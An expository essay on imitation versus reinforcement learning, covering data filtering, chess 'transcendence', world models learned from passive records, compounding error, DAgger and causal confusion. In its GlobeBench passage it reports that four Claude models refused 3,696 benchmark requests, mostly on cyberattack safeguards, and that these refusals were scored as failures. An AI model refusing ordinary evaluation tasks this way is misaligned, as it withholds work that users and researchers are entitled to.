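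The filter worked perfectly for the travellers because each route always took the same time. Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to show what happens when the reward depends on chance. The right lever always gives one point, and the left gives one point only half the time. The recorded player pulls each equally often. If an engineer keeps only the pulls that scored, the file contains twice as many right pulls as left ones, so a learner trained on it pulls right two times in three. Its average reward is 5/6, up from 3/4 for the recorded player, but always pulling right would give an average of 1.

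The learner falls short because the filter deleted the failures. Someone who saw only the filtered file could not tell whether the left lever often fails or the player just preferred the right one.

To recover some of the lost information, Qin and Springenberg weight each remaining record by the learner's current probability for the action divided by the original player's. In the lever example, if the learner starts with even odds and refits completely each time, its odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the right lever, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, continuing towards certainty. The method needs an estimate of how the original player behaved, including in failed attempts. The weights can become extreme, so in practice the researchers limit them.

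Their evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about a thousand solutions that other researchers had selected from 59,000 candidate questions and answers. It scored 66.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of thirty. They also had no access to the model that had written the solutions, so they calculated the weights using the Qwen model from before fine-tuning instead.

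The effect of filtering alone is clearer in the simulated robots that Qin and Springenberg discuss. The records for one, a hopping robot, came from a training run and included many poor attempts. Behaviour cloning on all the records scored 18.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's performance. Cloning only the best tenth scored 75.9. Two reinforcement learning methods that used all the records and their rewards reached about 95. Filtering helped less with a running robot, where it raised the cloning score from 36.6 to 40.6.

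Keeping the failures and training the model to avoid them can ruin the model, because it can always improve its score on a failed record by making that record even less likely, and the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this problem and notes that removing the failures gives the objective an upper limit and makes training stable. It treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every remaining record has a reward of one and the choice of records does not depend on the model. Another option is to keep the failures and label every record with its outcome, so that the model can learn what tends to follow each choice.

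Sutton's complaint that nothing in a language model's training makes one output better than another therefore doesn't apply to curated data. The check on Apertus's worked solutions acted as a reward, so Apertus learned from the consequences of other models' attempts. Whoever designs a filter decides what counts as success, such as politeness if the filter keeps only polite answers, and may do so without thinking of it as a reward.

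If supervised fine-tuning can come this close to reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious why companies use the more expensive method. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared several explanations and found most support for one that applies when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A system can then learn a fairly simple checker from examples and search only among policies that do well by that checker, which takes less data than learning the right policy directly. For the travellers, the checker is a clock, whereas a policy for a whole country would need to cover every river crossing, tide and rush hour.

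### Playing better than one's teachers

Filtering can make an imitator better than the average person in its records. Less obviously, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a chess imitator can sometimes outperform everyone in its records, even when nobody has filtered out the worse attempts.

Researchers trained separate chess models on games by human players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The games came from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. Each model learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. It received no reward, no rules and no picture of the board, although each transcript included the result of the game.

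To estimate the models' strength, the researchers had them play 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish, at three of its levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

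This improvement depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option when it generates text. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it has learned, while close to zero it almost always picks the most probable one. The two weaker models outplayed their teachers only at low temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this could not have happened at a temperature of 1. They assume, among other things, that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. A perfect imitator's average reward is then the average of its demonstrators' rewards, and at least one of them must do at least that well. For example, the learner that copies the travellers averages 35.5 minutes, and the travellers who took the ferry did better.

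Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players being imitated. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. An exact imitator also finds the best move only 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it plays the best move every time, because no single mistake is as common. The researchers found that most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions.

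The researchers suspect that the strongest model failed to improve because its teachers' moves varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The recorded moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, which leaves out most of the middle of a game.

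Voting does not help if most people make the same mistake. At a temperature near zero, the learner that copied the travellers always takes the bridge, and its average journey rises from 35.5 to 40 minutes. It then behaves the same as the learner rewarded for matching, because both always pick the most common choice in the file. Voting helps with chess players because their mistakes tend to differ, whereas the seventy travellers all chose the same slow route.

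Something similar may explain part of what Wu and colleagues found in mathematics. They tested their models at a temperature of 1, where a model trained with ordinary log loss still uses many of its less probable tokens. Dynamic fine-tuning pushed many tokens towards very high or very low probabilities during training, which made a low temperature less necessary later. Lowering the temperature of the ordinary model might have produced some of the same gain.

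Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and accuracy improved. This shows that reducing random errors helps outside chess, but it doesn't show that the models did better than the people who wrote their training text. The researchers describe their chess result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

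Suppose a tunnel under the river opens after the file is complete, and the crossing takes ten minutes. None of the hundred travellers used it, so a learner that copies them, filters them or takes a vote among them will never favour it. A learner that chooses its own routes and is rewarded for speed could find the tunnel by taking it once.

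## Can the effects of actions be learned from records of other people acting?

Besides copying the hundred travellers, a learner might use their file to find out how long each route takes, which is knowledge about the world and not only about travellers. Sutton doubts that language models acquire this sort of knowledge, and described them to Patel as "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people".

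### Which words the model has to predict

In pretraining, a language model has to predict everything in a programmer's log, including the error messages, which a model that only imitated the programmer would not produce.

If a stands for the actions in such a log and o for what the world returns, the log loss on the whole log splits into two sums:

loss = −Σ ln P(a | everything before it) − Σ ln P(o | everything before it, including the last action)

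Reducing the sum over actions trains a policy, and reducing the sum over responses trains a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes pretraining in much the same way, but warns that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately learning each action's effects. If most commands in a log succeed and print nothing, a model that always predicts no output will have a fairly low loss but will have learned very little about what commands do.

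Fine-tuning can remove the sum over responses, as it did for tool replies in Apertus. Developers can also leave out the user's messages, since the assistant isn't meant to write them.

| Part of the log | Pretraining | Fine-tuning an assistant | Training a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | predicted | predicted | only read |
| Error message | predicted | often only read | predicted |
| Next command | predicted | predicted | only read |

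*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar gap in the training of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It argues that this training has concentrated on choosing actions and neglected predicting the feedback. Some developers are now restoring the feedback to training. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), for example, trains agents both to choose actions and to predict the feedback.

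### Predicting what the environment does

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt tasks in text-only simulated environments, including a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They recorded what it did and what happened, even when it failed. They then fine-tuned two small pretrained models on these records to predict the environment's next response, but not GPT-4o's actions. Neither model had acted in these environments, so all of their data was passive.

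One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the exact response 99.87% of the time in the household, 98.60% in the laboratory and 79.05% in the shop. The best of the larger ready-made models, after seeing three examples in the prompt, reached 77.04%, 73.08% and 66.09%. The household and laboratory, where Qwen2.5-7B scored near-perfectly, follow fixed rules. The researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state in those two worlds, so it didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer. They gave it no such description for the shop.

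Small errors might still add up over a long task. To check this, Li and colleagues had seven AI agents carry out tasks inside the trained model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Six of the seven agents had not helped produce the training records. In the household, the agents succeeded in an average of 61.5% of tasks when they acted directly in the real environment, and 59.2% when their actions from the simulation were replayed there. In the shop, the rates were 30.2% and 20.1%.

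This is fairly direct evidence against Sutton, if he means that a system cannot learn the effects of actions from other people's actions. The actions here were another AI model's, but that makes no difference to the learner. However, learning took 40,000 recorded attempts for the household and 70,000 for the shop, and both worlds were fairly small.

General-purpose models do much worse on a broader test. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each task, a model is given the earlier turns of an interaction and one final action, and must predict the environment's response. The researchers found the correct answers by executing the actions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 20 models, at 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.13%. Every model failed the same 631 tasks.

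The models averaged 43.49% when the final action only looked something up, but 5.10% when it changed things it did not name. For example, if deleting a member from a library's database also cancels her reservations, a model's output can easily include the deletion but leave out that a book is now available to someone else. Most of these tasks also have long histories, so it's hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from these indirect effects and how much from keeping track of dozens of earlier turns.

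The scores also need care because a single wrong value fails the whole answer. Four Claude models refused a total of 3,696 requests, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and Saban and colleagues counted the refusals as failures. Their employer, Patronus AI, also had its own world model in the test, although it came nineteenth. More importantly for the argument with Sutton, these are finished models, so their scores don't show what pretraining alone achieves.

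The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of text games on which even strong models were unreliable, especially when the environment changed by itself or the answer required arithmetic. *MemWM* (2026) notes that comparing a prediction's wording with that of the real response can miss errors in the facts that matter. For example, a prediction of a shop's page that gets only the price wrong would score almost perfectly.

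Records used to predict the effects of actions need to include the bad outcomes that filtering for imitation removes. Deleting the slow journeys led the travellers' imitator to take the ferry, but someone who wants to predict journey times needs those journeys, because without them nothing in the file shows that the bridge takes 40 minutes. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a language model to predict the results of machine learning experiments before anyone runs them, keeps failed attempts for this reason. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, which are the ones it most needs to recognise.

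### Good predictions without the underlying law

Predicting recorded responses is different from knowing what would happen after an unusual action. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats trained in a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which suggested that they had a map of the maze and not just a memorised route. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions his rats in a review of whether language models have anything comparable, a question it calls contested.

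Much of the early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, usually called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, so the model seemed to be tracking them.

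Researchers tested whether the model represents the board by using a *probe*, a simple separate model that predicts the state of the game from the network's internal numbers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on games of random legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) puts the number of these synthetic games at about 23.8 million. No people played them, so the model can't have learned anything about the board by mimicking people who understood the game.

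In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) doubt that probes can settle whether a model has learned the mechanics of a system, partly because probe results depend on how researchers describe the board. They tested how a model learns something new. A model that has learned the mechanics should need only a little training on a related task to apply them to the rest of that task.

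Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly on new systems, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

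m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described them, it returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample of solar systems, which doesn't even mention distance. For four other samples it returned four other formulas, all of them nonsense. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

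The Othello results were similar. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the whole board from the moves so far. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information to predict the next move but lost some of the rest, as one would expect if nothing in training depended on the rest.

The model may have failed to learn about forces from planetary orbits for a similar reason. Astronomers could predict orbits very precisely with Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained them, and those ellipses are enough as long as nothing disturbs the planet. Predicting what happens when a passing star pulls a planet off course requires knowing about forces, but nothing disturbs a planet in any of the ten million simulations, so they are poor data for learning what an intervention would do. Language models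 have an advantage because their training text contains Newton's law and many accounts of people pushing, heating and breaking things.

### Learning how to find out

Whether the records describe interventions makes a large difference to what can be learned from them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to do science from records of someone else's experiments. They were responding to a common argument, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a system that only fits observed data learns which things occur together but not what causes what.

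Their simplest experiment uses five quantities, A to E, connected by a hidden network of causes that changes every episode. An expert program first sets each quantity in turn and observes how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses the results to choose the best action. The researchers trained an agent to copy the expert by behaviour cloning. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

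In the test, the agent had to act for itself in networks where D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The agent experimented, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. If it had only memorised which quantities matter, it would have ignored D. Simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever earlier action had gone with the highest value of E, fitted its choices less well.

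The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten quantities, a cue marked the five relevant ones, and the agent learned to test only those, once each, even for combinations absent from the training records.

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. It read descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could find out by changing a feature of an object and seeing whether choosing that object earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features, such as colour and shape, ever determined the reward. The model then faced a case where the third feature did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples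 that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model can do with a good prompt, and it might do worse with an ordinary user's.

Lampinen and colleagues explain these results by pointing out that a passive learner's data can contain other people's interventions. Pearl's argument tends to merge passive learning with learning from data that contain no interventions. A chemist's notebook still records the results of experiments when somebody else reads it, and the internet is full of lab reports and accounts of people debugging their programs.

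But the agent learned from the expert's records only how to find out causes. During the test, with its weights fixed, it discovered that D affects E in this particular network by setting D and looking at the result. When the researchers let it only observe then, it could not work out what it needed to know. This fits both Patel's hope that imitation can prepare a system for later experience and Sutton's insistence that some facts have to come from acting.

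The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The networks were small and had no feedback loops, the range of possible experiments was narrow, and the supply of expert records was unlimited. The researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### Identical data, different results

In the best-known comparison of active and passive learners, published in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. On a later test, the kittens that had walked distinguished a shallow edge from an apparent drop, while the carried ones showed no sign of doing so. In a follow-up, Hein and colleagues covered one of each kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while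 it rode. The kittens passed the test only with the eye they had used while walking.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave stationary kittens something interesting to look at, toy cars racing around a track, and these kittens learned to judge depth. The carried kittens in the original experiment may have failed to learn because they were paying less attention.

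Active and passive learning can be compared more cleanly in computer programs, because a passive program can't get bored. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built pairs of identical learners for Atari video games. The active learner played, and both trained on the resulting data in the same batches and the same order. Each learner estimated how many points every possible action would eventually bring and chose the action with the highest estimate.

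Across 57 games, the passive twin generally failed to learn from data that was sufficient for the active twin. After 100 million steps, the twins differed on the best action in more than 75% of situations on average.

Suppose a traveller wrongly believes that the ferry takes five minutes. If she chooses her own route, she takes the ferry, arrives after 25 minutes and corrects her belief. If she only hears about the journeys of a friend who always takes the bridge, she keeps the false belief and acts on it the first time she travels alone. Neural networks are prone to such mistakes because they extend what they have learned to actions that seldom appear in the data.

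Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment, starting with a learner that already played well. They copied it, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy started with the same weights, so it was exactly as good as the player it was learning from, but it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. In the original experiment, additional training on the same data made the passive twin worse, so too little training was not the problem.

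When 10 to 20% of the passive twin's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Making the active player choose more random actions also helped, because the data then covered more of the alternatives.

This result does not apply directly to imitation, because the passive twin was trained to estimate the value of every action, including those it had hardly seen, rather than to copy the active twin. When the researchers instead trained it to reproduce the active twin's estimates, the gap became much smaller and in some games closed. The agents of Lampinen and colleagues had an easier task in this respect, because they could copy an expert that deliberately tried everything. Passive records seem to be good enough for learning about the actions they cover well, but dangerous to rely on for judging others.

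### Asking for a result

Records that include outcomes can also guide a choice more directly. *Decision Transformer*, a method introduced in 2021, treats reinforcement learning as prediction. It trains a model on records to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use the model, one enters the desired reward and takes the action it predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, call the general approach reinforcement learning via supervised learning.

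One could put each traveller's journey time before the route in the record. The model then learns which routes people took for a given journey time. Given a time of 30 minutes or less, it predicts the ferry, because everyone who arrived that quickly took it. Filtering gives the same prediction, but this method doesn't require deleting the other records, and the same model can predict routes for other journey times.

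The records might also include ten people who tried a shortcut across the sandbanks. One got through in 10 minutes, and the other nine had to turn back and took 120, so the shortcut takes 109 minutes on average. If a user asks the model for an arrival within 15 minutes, only one record fits, and the model recommends the shortcut with 100% probability.

Bayes' rule shows where this comes from:

P(route | time) = P(route) × P(time | route) / P(time)

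The model has learned the left-hand side, the probability that someone with this arrival time had used this route. For the shortcut and an arrival within 15 minutes, it is 100%. A traveller choosing a route needs P(time | route), the probability of the arrival time if she takes the route, which is only 10%. If her train leaves in 15 minutes, she should still try the shortcut, since no other route gives her a chance of catching it. But if she only wants a quick journey, asking the model for the best time in the file is a very bad way to choose a route.

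Paster and colleagues give an example in which the method fails even though the requested result is available with certainty. A player has three options, which appear equally often in the records. The first always yields one point. The second yields one point half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third never yields exactly one point. When asked for exactly one point, the model chooses the second option a third of the time, because that option accounts for a third of the records with that result. The model therefore averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17 points. More records don't help, because the proportion stays the same.

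They confirmed this in three tests involving chance, scored so that 1.0 is the best possible average. Asking for a reward in this way scored −0.02 on a gambling task, 0.80 at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moved at random, and 0.57 at the number puzzle 2048. The problem had not shown up in earlier tests because they mostly used games and simulated robots in which the same actions nearly always lead to the same result.

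To fix this, they ask for an average instead of a single result. A program sorts the records into groups that depend on what the player did but not on luck, then relabels every record with the average reward of its group. This raised the three scores to 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. For the travellers, all ten people who tried the shortcut would get the label "109 minutes", including the lucky one, and asking for the shortest time would lead to the ferry.

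*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that the same kind of model learns something different when the order of the record is reversed. If the route comes before the time, next-token prediction teaches the model how long each route takes, including that the shortcut takes 10 minutes one time in ten and 120 minutes otherwise. A separate step can then calculate each route's average time and choose a route.

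| What one asks of the same 110 records | Choice | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| What do most people do? | bridge | 40 minutes |
| What had people done who arrived within 30 minutes? | ferry 30 times in 31, otherwise the shortcut | 27.7 minutes |
| What had people done who arrived within 15 minutes? | shortcut | 109 minutes |
| How long does each route take on average? | ferry | 25 minutes |

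In ordinary text, a decision may come before its result, as in a diary, or after it, as in a magazine profile of a millionaire that begins with the fortune and then describes the gamble that produced it. A model trained on both could learn from the diaries how such gambles usually end, and still recommend one when asked how millionaires got rich. Even the diaries could mislead it if the people who gambled knew something they never wrote down.

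## What goes wrong when a system trained on records has to act for itself?

A car trained on a careful driver's records has few examples to copy once it drifts towards the verge. One small mistake therefore makes another more likely, and each takes the car further from the situations in the records. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

### How fast small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if things could not be worse. Suppose also that the system disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. Then

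system's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

T appears twice because a longer task gives the system more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps afterwards that the mistake can affect. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10, the equivalent of ten completely bad steps in a hundred. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling T raises these figures to 40 and 0.2.

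Suppose the system leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets back. On average, it spends 4.9 steps out of 100 off the road, or 18.8 out of 200. Both figures are about half the bound, and the time off the road nearly quadruples when the task doubles in length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that on some problems the extra error grows with the square of the task length, T.

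The extra cost depends largely on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches. If a good driver needs three steps to get back to the middle of the lane, u is about 3 and the bound is 0.3. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be close to T, and the bound is hardly better than before.

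### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

To get a low error rate in the situations that the system reaches, one can train it on those situations. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a program records each situation and what she did.
2. Engineers train the system to copy her.
3. The system drives, and the program records the situations it gets into.
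4. The expert says what she would have done in each of them.
5. Engineers add her answers to all the earlier records, retrain the system on the whole collection and go back to step 3.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person drove laps to demonstrate the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because they were all much alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its records contained no examples of getting free. DAgger added the stuck positions to the training data, and the player learned to get out of them.

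The last test of DAgger is closer to language. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, and 83.6% when researchers trained it on the correct previous letter, as in the teacher forcing used for language models. Training it with DAgger on its own guesses, including the mistakes, raised this to 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because the previous letter is only a small part of the program's input.

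DAgger gives the learner some experience in Sutton's sense, since the learner acts and its actions affect which situations it faces next. But it still learns what to do from the expert's answers, not from the results of its actions. If the expert always takes the bridge because she has never heard of the ferry, a system trained with DAgger will take the bridge too, no matter how many trips it makes.

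### Must the error grow with the length of the task?

The quadratic bound led many researchers to think that learning from fixed records was fundamentally worse than learning with an expert available to consult. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the difference is smaller than it seemed.

Two systems with the same error rate of 0.001 per step can perform very differently over runs of 100 steps. One might match the expert in 999 runs out of 1,000 and be wrong at every step of the other run. The second might make a single wrong step in about one run in ten. If any mistake can ruin a run and add a penalty of up to 100, the average added penalty is at most 0.1 for the first system but could be about 10 for the second.

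Foster and colleagues therefore count runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the share of runs in which the system would disagree with the expert at least once, and R the largest possible loss in a run. The system's average loss then exceeds the expert's by at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the system acts, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The expert's records are therefore enough to estimate it.

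They then prove that minimising log loss on n recorded runs keeps ρ small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. If it chooses from a million, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee with 95% confidence that the extra cost is at most 1% of R. This is true whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000. If every step can cost up to 1, R itself is T, so the extra cost can still grow in proportion to the length of the task, but no longer with its square.

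This result depends on three assumptions. One of the policies the learner can choose must match the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do, because otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length of the task and the bound becomes quadratic again. And the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

People who write text don't meet the last condition, since they can continue the same opening in many ways. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's shrinks only with the square root of n. If every step adds to the score, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length. If the total score stays within a fixed range, as when a program either works or doesn't, the guarantee still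 doesn't depend on length.

Under these assumptions, no interactive method such as DAgger can beat learning from records in every case. This need not contradict the kart experiment. The kart's steering was a simple weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken picture of the track, so it probably could not have matched a person's steering whatever its weights. When the learner cannot match the expert, the earlier dependence on length can return, and practice in recovering from mistakes becomes valuable.

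In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the imitator and the expert stayed about the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. In their only test with a language model, they trained a small GPT-2-style model to close nested brackets in the right order, then trained a new network of the same design to imitate it. This imitator did worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the task itself becoming more complex, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did increase with length. Longer tasks for real language models are usually more complex too, so imitators may still do worse on them even if this explanation is right.

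### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements isn't useful when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. If the expert turned the wheel by 3.000 degrees and the system turns it by 3.001, that counts as a disagreement, so practically every run contains one. The important question is then whether these tiny differences grow during the run.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that an imitator's errors can grow rapidly even in very forgiving conditions. They study *stable* systems, in which the effect of a nudge quickly dies away, like that of a tap on a marble at the bottom of a bowl. They call an imitator simple if its average action depends smoothly on the current situation alone and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere. In the examples they construct, a simple imitator's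 error grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. That power is about 130 after 100 steps and more than 17,000 after 200.

Their explanation is that the records may fit two different worlds. The expert's corrections keep the controlled system stable in the real world but would destabilise it in the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. If it does imitate her, its corrections amplify its errors in at least one world consistent with the records. The result applies to any method that learns only from the records, even if it is also given the costs. If the controlled system is unstable to start with, like a broom balanced on a hand, more complicated imitators can't avoid the exponential growth in the worst case either.

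Robotics engineers already use some techniques that seem to help with stable systems. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot commits to several actions before looking again. In a simulation of one of the difficult examples, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually turning random noise into a plausible movement, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But doing nothing eventually did better than all the trained policies on this system, because the errors from doing nothing did not accumulate.

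Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple behaviour cloning works if the expert's records cover a wide enough range of possible situations. This gives some theoretical support for the easy precaution of having the driver start some of her recorded trips from the verge.

These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its imitator did no worse over 500 steps than over 50. The result is also less of a concern for language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens, than for robots.

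### Copying the wrong cause

A system can match the records closely and still fail when it acts for itself, because it has learned to respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light and the driver was reacting to a pedestrian.

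Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds out of every thirty. Each picture includes an indicator light that shows whether she was braking a moment earlier. A system that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from her in only two pictures out of 300, one when she starts braking and one when she stops, so it matches her 99.3% of the time. When the system drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

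Testing the system on more of the driver's records would not reveal the problem, since the light is on whenever the driver brakes in those too. de Haan and colleagues showed this with video games and simulated control tasks by adding the player's previous action to what the imitator could see. In Pong, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in new records better than one that didn't, but played worse. Across the tasks, imitators that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or failed completely.

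The same thing seems to happen without anyone arranging it. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from other researchers, who trained two versions of a driving system in a realistic video game. One version received information about where the car had been, which also revealed much of what the driver had just done.

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting new records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
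| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but every measure of actual driving favours the version that was worse at predicting.

To find the right cause, de Haan and colleagues first train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. A simulated hopping robot with 14 inputs, for example, has 16,384 possible subsets. They then look for the best subset, either by letting the system act and recording only its total reward for each run, or by asking an expert about situations in which the subsets would lead to different actions. On the hopping robot and a simpler driving task, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the true causes and regain most of the lost performance. Asking the expert also helped on these two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but on the Atari games only trial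 runs worked. The method needs inputs that separate the possible causes, which a raw picture doesn't provide.

This supports Sutton more directly than compounding error does. The driver's records could not show what made her brake, but a few dozen attempts, each with a single score, can settle this kind of question. It is also consistent with the success of Lampinen's passive agents, whose expert deliberately changed one quantity at a time. Ordinary drivers don't experiment with their brake lights in this way, but if the bulb had been broken on some of the recorded trips, the records would have shown that the driver still braked when the light was out.

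### Treating one's own action as evidence

In the braking example, the pedestrian was visible in the picture, and the system could have learned to look for pedestrians. In other cases, the expert acted on information the records leave out. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both problems as cases of a hidden common cause. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains what goes wrong when the records omit information the expert used.

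Suppose a patient needs either drug A or drug B, with equal probability, and a test shows which. In the records, a doctor reads the test and gives the right drug, but the file lists only the drug and the outcome. Someone who reads that the doctor gave A can correctly infer that the test showed A. Now a system trained on the file has to treat a new patient without seeing the test. Half of the recorded patients got A, so it picks A with probability 1/2. If it picks A and then treats that choice as if a doctor had made it, its probability that the test showed A rises from 1/2 to 1, and it predicts with certainty that the patient will recover. The probability should have stayed at 1/2, because the system's choice was effectively random.

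Feedback doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the doctor follows the test only 90% of the time, the right drug works in 80% of cases, and the wrong one in 40%. By Bayes' rule, if the system counts its own choice as evidence, then

P(test | drug, outcome) ∝ P(test) × P(drug | test) × P(outcome | test, drug)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor describes how the doctor chose. It doesn't apply when the system made the choice without the test, so the correct formula leaves it out:

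P(test | do(drug), outcome) ∝ P(test) × P(outcome | test, drug)

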